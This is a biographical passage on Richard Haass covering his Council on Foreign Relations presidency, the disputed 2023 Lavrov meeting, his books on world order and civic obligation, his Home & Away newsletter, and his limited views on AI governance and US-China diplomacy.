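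Critics have long seen the Council as the home of a foreign policy establishment whose members agree with each other too much. Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Barack Obama, called that establishment "the Blob" in 2016, with its support for the Iraq war in mind. Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) that its members benefit from favouring an ambitious American role abroad and seldom face consequences for their mistakes.

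Haass's own writing partly supports the critics. In the Council's *Annual Report 2014*, he described the founders' mission as making the case for American engagement in the world. In the *Annual Report 2018*, he wrote that internationalism was "built into our institutional DNA". An organisation can take no position on any treaty or war and still lean heavily towards one side of the larger argument about how much the United States should do abroad.

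Haass defended the Council by saying it was committed to a way of working, not to policy outcomes. In his farewell essay he said that readers of *Foreign Affairs* or a fellow's book could not know the conclusion in advance. There is some support for this claim. In May 2023 the Council put Andrew Bacevich, a prominent critic of American military intervention, on a public panel about Ukraine.

Iraq partly supports both sides. In 2002 Kenneth Pollack, who ran the Council's national security studies, argued in *Foreign Affairs* for an invasion, while Haass, soon to be the Council's president, argued against it inside the government. They disagreed about the war, but both thought the United States had to contain or remove Saddam. The critics are more convincing when they say the debate has limits than when they suggest that everyone in it thinks alike. Having members nominate new members probably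 helps to maintain those limits.

The main public dispute over a donor came in 2019, when the Council accepted $12 million from Len Blavatnik, a Soviet-born American and British businessman, for its internship programme. A group of Russia specialists and anti-corruption campaigners objected in a letter to Haass and the board, saying that Blavatnik had close ties to the Kremlin and was using gifts to Western institutions to improve his image and gain access to political circles. Blavatnik has rejected that account of his ties, and the Council kept the money.

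Rubenstein later wrote that an endowment gift had let the Council pay its interns and draw them from a wider range of backgrounds. That is a real benefit, but it does not answer the letter, which was about what the donor gained. Haass wrote in 2023 that independence often means refusing money, or else accepting it with full transparency and complete freedom of action. The Council was open about this gift, and interns do not write its reports, so the gift seems to meet his conditions for accepting money. Whether the Council should have refused it depends on how much weight one gives to the prestige a donor gains from the Council.

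### The meeting with Lavrov

Haass sometimes took part in diplomacy as a private citizen while running the Council, as in the Northern Ireland talks of 2013. The most disputed case became public on 6 July 2023, days after he left.

NBC News reported that former American officials had held secret talks with Russians thought to be close to the Kremlin, hoping to lay the groundwork for negotiations over Ukraine. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, had met some of the Americans for several hours in New York that April. Fox News (2023), summarising the report, named Haass among the former officials, along with Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham, two of the Council's Russia and Europe experts who had both worked in the White House. People briefed on the talks told NBC that the subjects included Russian-held territory that Ukraine might never be able to free (Responsible Statecraft, 2023).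 According to Euromaidan Press' *US offered Russia “fair” elections in occupied Ukraine in secret talks*, the three men briefed the National Security Council staff afterwards.

Such meetings are usually called Track II talks when all participants are private citizens, and Track 1.5 when one side sends serving officials, as Russia did here. The State Department told Reuters that the administration had not authorized the talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the government had passed no messages through the meeting (Bloomberg, *Former Council on Foreign Relations Chief Defends Russia Meetings*, 2023). A Russian spokeswoman said the meeting took place on 24 April, called it an ordinary discussion with Council members and denied that anyone had discussed a peace plan.

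In *Jaw to Jaw* (2023), Haass confirmed that he attended the meeting but would not say what was discussed. He argued that private meetings keep a channel open when official channels are absent or useless, and let people test ideas they could not raise officially. He wrote that these were "conversations, not negotiations", and that the participants spoke only for themselves and kept the government informed. He told NPR's A Martínez that he did not think the meeting was dangerous (*U.S. domestic instability might make the world a more dangerous place*, 2023).

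Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, objected to the unofficial talks with Russia, saying that Ukrainians have to be present in any discussion of their country's future. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, quoted him in *Please Stop Breathlessly Reporting Every Unofficial U.S. Interaction with Russia, Please* but thought the fuss was overdone. Drezner argued that little seemed to have come of the talks, and that even a fruitless conversation can reveal what the other side is telling itself.

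McFaul's objection matters most if NBC was right that the group discussed territory. Haass himself wrote that diplomacy should be done with Ukraine's government and not to it, which is hard to reconcile with discussing the fate of Ukrainian territory with Lavrov with no Ukrainian present. His answer that nobody was negotiating is fair as far as American commitments go, but Lavrov could still learn how influential Americans expected the war to end. Haass also said he did not speak for the Council, but the Russian government described the meeting as one with Council members.

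Some of the anger was really about an article, *The West Needs a New Strategy in Ukraine*, in which Haass and Kupchan (2023) predicted a bloody stalemate because Russia's numbers would offset Ukraine's skill, morale and Western weapons. They wanted the West to send tanks and long-range missiles at once so that Ukraine could take back as much land as possible that summer. When the fighting season ended, Western governments would then propose a ceasefire, with both armies pulling back from the front line and neutral observers monitoring it.

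Ukraine and Russia would then negotiate over territory, while NATO and Russia held separate talks on arms control and European security. Russia might get limited relief from sanctions. Ukraine would keep its claim to all its land and continue to receive weapons. It would also get a security pact with some NATO members and economic support from the European Union. They wrote that conditions were "not yet ripe" for a settlement, applying the idea of ripeness that Haass had taken from Cyprus forty years earlier.

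Haass and Kupchan disagreed with Biden's policy mainly over who should set the aims of the war. They thought Washington should stop letting Ukraine define success, because Ukraine's goals were starting to conflict with other American needs, including preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Opponents feared that planning a ceasefire would lead Putin to think he only had to wait. One critic, Pwnallthethings, wrote in *Unofficial meetings with Russian officials isn't diplomacy* that the two men had produced an article shortly after meeting Lavrov, and gave this as an example of how Moscow uses such talks. The dates do not fit the article discussed here, which was out by 18 April, six days before the meeting.

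Ukraine's offensive that summer failed to break the Russian lines. In *Redefining Success in Ukraine*, Haass and Kupchan argued that time would not favour Ukraine in a long, intense war. They had been right about the stalemate, but their first plan to make a ceasefire attractive to Putin had depended on Ukrainian gains, which Ukraine did not make.

### The succession

On 19 October 2022, The New York Times' *Richard Haass to Step Down as Council on Foreign Relations Chief* (2022) reported Haass's decision to leave. This was six months before the Lavrov meeting, so the dispute over it played no part in his departure. The board set up a search committee and on 1 March 2023 named Froman, Obama's former trade representative, as his successor (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Haass handed over to him on 30 June.

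The board made Haass president emeritus, an honorary title it had also given Gelb in 2003. Haass also became a senior counselor at Centerview Partners, an investment bank.

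## Books, newsletter and views on artificial intelligence

Between 2013 and 2023 Haass published four books for general readers. In the first and the last he argued that the greatest danger to the United States came from inside the country. In 2013 he was mostly worried about debt, schools and roads, and by 2023 he was worried about the state of American democracy.

### American power and world order

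Haass (2013), in *Foreign Policy Begins at Home*, argued that failing infrastructure, weak schools, an outdated immigration system and growing debt were eroding American power. He thought these problems would make it hard for the United States to pay for its foreign policy or set an example that others wanted to follow. Tax rises and cuts to other spending would not fix the debt, in his view, unless the government also controlled entitlements, the benefit programmes such as Medicare that pay everyone who qualifies. Abroad, he wanted the United States to strictly limit humanitarian interventions and wars of choice meant to remake other societies, and to concentrate instead on the balance of power in Asia, economic ties with its neighbours and joint responses to global problems.

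Haass believed the country had time for this because no great rival directly threatened it. He called the world nonpolar, meaning power had spread among many states, companies, international bodies and armed groups. He called the period a respite and did not claim to know how long it would last. Russia annexed Crimea thirteen months after the book came out.

*A World in Disarray*, published in January 2017, was much gloomier. Haass thought the world order that had developed since the Second World War was failing. By world order he meant the rules, institutions and balance of power that limit conflict between states and let them cooperate. It was failing, he thought, partly because power had spread and partly because problems such as climate change and cyberattacks had outgrown the institutions meant to handle them. He also blamed President George W. Bush for invading Iraq, and President Barack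 Obama for helping to overthrow Libya's ruler without a serious plan for what came next and then failing to enforce his own warning to Syria about chemical weapons.

Haass's remedy was sovereign obligation, which would keep the traditional rule that governments respect each other's borders and stay out of each other's internal affairs, but add duties to other states for what crosses a country's borders. The 2017 proposal deals with what governments owe to other countries, whereas his 2002 argument about sovereignty had also covered how they treated their own people.

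Infectious disease is the easiest example. A government with a dangerous outbreak on its territory has a duty to other countries to detect, report and try to contain it. Haass thought the idea was already well advanced in this field, and he was right about the rules. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, give a government 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) once it concludes that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

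Three years later, COVID-19 showed that such rules can do little when a powerful government is slow to share information. WHO staff in China learned of the first cases from a Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December 2019. The Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. The WHO could ask them for information but could not penalise them for withholding it.

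The obvious objection to sovereign obligation is that nobody can enforce it. Haass expected governments to need years of consultation to agree on the duties. Other states could then reward governments that met them and impose sanctions on those that did not, but such pressure works much better on a small country than on China or the United States. Even an unenforced duty gives other governments an agreed basis for complaint. The idea also needs a powerful country to promote it, and Haass published his proposal ten days before Donald Trump took office. That June Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

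### Trump and the Republican Party

Haass met Trump in 2015 to advise him on foreign affairs, as he would have done for any presidential candidate. He told Baker, in *To Foreign Policy Veteran, the Real Danger Is at Home*, that he had been "dead wrong" to assume the weight of the office would moderate Trump, and that if anything Trump became more radical. Haass had been a Republican for more than forty years, though he sometimes voted for Democrats. He had renounced the party by 2020, and he publicly declared himself unaffiliated after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

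Baker interviewed Haass as Haass was leaving the Council in mid-2023. For years, audiences had been asking Haass what kept him up at night, usually suggesting Russia, China or terrorism. His answer was now "It's us." He considered the United States itself the most serious danger to world security because its friends could no longer depend on it. Foreign leaders kept asking him whether Trump or Joe Biden was the exception.

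This was a startling claim from a foreign policy specialist while Russia was fighting a major war in Europe. He argued that a reasonably united United States could probably manage the threats from abroad but a divided one could not, and that each failure would deepen the divisions. At the New York launch of his 2023 book, which the Council on Foreign Relations transcribed, he added that events such as the Capitol attack encouraged Vladimir Putin to think he could act more freely. That is plausible, but it describes American division more as something that worsens other dangers than as a danger of the same kind.

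Haass also told Baker that this period was worse than 1968 or the other troubled times of the past century, because those had not threatened the political system. That reason is hard to accept for the segregation era, when Southern states kept millions of Black Americans from voting.

Haass has said he was surprised to turn to domestic politics, and that five or ten years earlier he would not have expected to write about American democracy. His 2013 writing makes the turn less surprising than he suggests. He reused its title, *Foreign Policy Begins at Home*, for an August 2023 essay arguing that Americans had to come together across party lines to deter enemies and protect their allies (Haass, 2023). But his diagnosis had changed. Congress could in principle fix the problems of 2013 by passing laws, and he now doubted that American politics could produce them.

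### Books for citizens

Two of his books tried to address this by writing for ordinary readers. *The World* (Haass, 2020) covered in 400 pages the history, regional politics and global problems that he thought anyone needed to understand to follow the news. He called this knowledge global literacy. The book came out in May 2020, after COVID-19 had spread from Wuhan and closed American schools, which supported his argument that the oceans on either side of the country "are not moats".

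In *The Bill of Obligations* (2023), Haass says that Americans argue mostly about rights, and that rights conflict. One person's right to own a gun conflicts with another's right to public safety, and during the pandemic the right to refuse a vaccine conflicted with the right to stay healthy. If people talk only about rights, he expects gridlock at best and violence at worst. To accompany the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, he proposes ten obligations that citizens owe to each other and to the country. They include being informed, getting involved, staying open to compromise, remaining civil, rejecting violence, supporting the teaching of civics and putting country first. The obligations would not be law, but Haass hopes people will accept them because they are right, and he wants voters to remove politicians who ignore them.

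In *The Obligations of American Citizens, With Richard Haass*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from the day the book came out, he gave several reasons why Americans' sense of obligation had weakened. Few Americans now serve in the military, where people from different regions and classes once met. Americans pick news sources that suit them, and most can finish high school and university without studying how their government works. People who think the country has done nothing for them also feel they owe it less.

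James Lindsay, the podcast's host, asked about the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, which House Republicans were refusing to raise without spending cuts. Haass, who had recommended compromise, replied that people should stand firm on the big principles and be flexible on details. He thought the country had too much debt, but he called it reckless to hold the economy hostage over money already spent, and wanted separate talks about future taxes and spending. In June 2023 Congress suspended the ceiling in a deal that also limited spending, a compromise reached through the kind of bargaining he had condemned.

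At the book's Washington launch, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DC Book Launch*, Haass illustrated what he means by putting country first with a vote of his own. In a November 2022 race, he agreed with one candidate on about 90 percent of the issues and with the other on about 10 percent. He voted for the second, despite their policy disagreements, because the first denied the result of the 2020 presidential election.

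Drawing on his time in Northern Ireland, Haass no longer found it far-fetched that the United States could have scattered political violence like that of the Troubles, though he did not expect another civil war between North and South. He rated his concern about American democracy at eight or nine out of ten.

Baker called the obligations "admittedly bromides", though often elusive ones. Mary Louise Kelly, the radio journalist who interviewed Haass at the Washington launch, asked whether the project was naive, since he was speaking to people who had come out on a wet night to think about democracy. Haass had already partly answered her. While researching the book, he had read many good proposals for changing voting rules, electoral districts and the Supreme Court, and concluded that they would not be adopted. He wanted to create a political climate in which decent ideas had a chance. But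 politicians often refuse to compromise because the present rules reward them for refusing, and better habits among citizens may not be enough to change that.

He told Kelly that after leaving the Council he would probably spend part of his time producing a civics curriculum for a few states to try out. A national curriculum seemed impossible to him in the short run because education had become so political.

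### *Home & Away*

Haass started his newsletter, *Home & Away*, while he still ran the Council on Foreign Relations. On 26 January 2023, the Council advertised the new, free newsletter alongside his book in an email titled *New Book From Richard Haass, "The Bill of Obligations"*. It promised readers "weekly insights on citizenship and democracy" and analysis of foreign policy.

By April 2026 Haass had published about 200 issues of *Home & Away*, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Ten were special editions on the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran about five weeks earlier. The newsletter is still free and still covers both of its original subjects, but Haass now devotes much of it to criticizing Trump's second term. He also sometimes writes about golf and American football.

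In *Special Edition* that December, Haass (2025) called the administration's new National Security Strategy the biggest redirection of American foreign policy since the start of the Cold War. The strategy prioritized commerce and the Western Hemisphere, and was harsher on Europe than on Russia. Haass considered it unilateralist but not isolationist.

Six weeks later, he also found isolationism in Trump's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Trump had been demanding Greenland, a Danish territory, and at Davos he dropped his threats of force and tariffs. In *Rupture*, Haass (2026) agreed that Greenland was becoming more important but pointed out that a 1951 agreement already let the United States meet its defence needs there. He thought the episode had damaged NATO for no gain, and wrote that "a post-American world is fast emerging", largely because the United States was dismantling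 the order it had built. That also makes sovereign obligation harder to achieve, because it needs a leading power willing to accept duties of its own.

The same issue has an example of Haass looking for a middle position on immigration. He opposed both the administration's mass deportations and the campaign to abolish ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. He proposed keeping the agency but giving its officers better training and body cameras, and taking away their masks.

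In June, Haass (2026) wrote in *Strait is the Gate* that the Iran war was an unnecessary war of choice that had left the United States, Israel and the Gulf states worse off. He objected that the memorandum ending the war let Iran oversee shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and, after sixty days, charge what amounted to transit fees.

He also took up the Catholic doctrine of just war, which Pope Leo XIV was about to discuss with his cardinals. Haass asked how much risk a country should run by holding back if a mistake could kill thousands of its citizens. He called the requirement that a war be likely to succeed close to meaningless, because every leader who starts one expects to win. These are fair objections, and they resemble Kenneth Pollack's complaint that Haass's own test for a necessary war was subjective. Haass wants the Church to overhaul its doctrine, but he kept using his own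 test without revisiting that criticism.

In domestic politics, Haass warned that far-left candidates who had won Democratic primaries in New York were "anti-police, anti-prison, anti-defense, anti-business, and anti-Israel". One reader replied that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the country's best-known democratic socialists, were hardly anti-police, and that scare language had distorted political debate. The complaint has some force because Haass counts civility among a citizen's duties. He blamed such results, and the rise of Trump's movement, on closed primaries, which exclude voters from outside the party and let a small number of ideological voters choose the nominee. Changing this would require the kind of electoral reform he had set aside in 2023 as unlikely.

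Since leaving the Council, Haass has taken posts at Centerview Partners and New York University. He became a Distinguished University Scholar at the university's School of Professional Studies in 2025, according to the Council. He also hosts a podcast, *Alternate Shots*, with John Ellis, a former political analyst and columnist who runs the daily newsletter *News Items*. They discuss three subjects in each episode, the last from sport, and had reached their ninth episode by 5 December 2025.

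### Artificial intelligence

AI is a small part of Haass's work, and he approaches it as a generalist. When he recommended Ellis's newsletter to Kelly in 2023, he said it contained a lot of science, "which is not something I'm necessarily comfortable with".

That September, in his column *The New World Disorder, where bad news outweighs the good*, Haass compared the state of the world to an old joke about the Soviet economy, in which the short answer is "good" and the longer one is "not good". The *Irish Examiner*'s introductory line listed an "AI arms race" alongside the war in Ukraine among the reasons for gloom. Editors usually write such lines, so this is weak evidence of how much weight Haass himself gave AI.

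On the podcast Alternate Shots, AI first came up mainly as a business story. In *Episode 11*, a review of 2025, the hosts discussed "the AI bubble that isn't", a reference to the fear that investors had paid far too much for AI companies. In *From Munich to Machine Learning*, released in February 2026, they discussed how AI was changing companies sooner than expected and threatening older software businesses, leading some investors to bet that software shares would fall. The published descriptions of both episodes give the hosts' views jointly, so neither view can safely be treated as Haass's own. He has a professional interest in the subject because Centerview advises companies on mergers and other deals.

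In a later episode of Alternate Shots, *Pope Leo, AI, and the Knicks*, the hosts discussed an encyclical (a formal papal letter) in which Leo had warned against surrendering human judgement to machines. They covered the backlash against Silicon Valley's power, possible regulation, competition with China and an unexpected alliance of critics that included populists and evangelicals. Haass argued that the debate over AI was quickly becoming one about governance.

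Haass's most practical suggestion was to make diplomacy between the United States and China routine. He spoke by video to a conference in Hong Kong on 12 June 2026, a few weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. Nurmamat (2026), in *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era*, quoted him as saying that this diplomacy had to be "institutionalised and regularised", so that a meeting of senior officials would no longer be news. Nurmamat also paraphrased him as wanting more cooperation on technologies such as AI and more transparency.

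Routine meetings would make it easier for the two governments to keep talking during a quarrel. Two weeks later, in *Home & Away*, Haass urged Washington to approve an arms sale to Taiwan even if Xi Jinping cancelled a visit over it. Such a cancellation would matter less if officials met regularly. But Nurmamat's report contains no proposal from Haass on which AI dangers the meetings should address first, what each government should disclose or how the other could check it. Checking would be difficult because satellites, which can photograph missile silos, cannot show what is being trained in a data centre. Washington is also restricting China's access to advanced chips, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust offers of cooperation.

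Haass did not mention AI in his newsletters on the National Security Strategy, Greenland and the Iran war, although the strategy named AI as a technology in which the United States should lead. In the published accounts of his remarks, he also does not connect AI with sovereign obligation, a concept he designed for dangers that cross borders. Applied to AI, the concept might require a government to warn other countries promptly if someone stole a dangerous model from a company on its territory, much as it now has to report an outbreak. Such a duty would be even harder to enforce than the health rules, because a stolen model can be copied without anyone abroad noticing, while a new disease eventually puts people in hospital in other countries.
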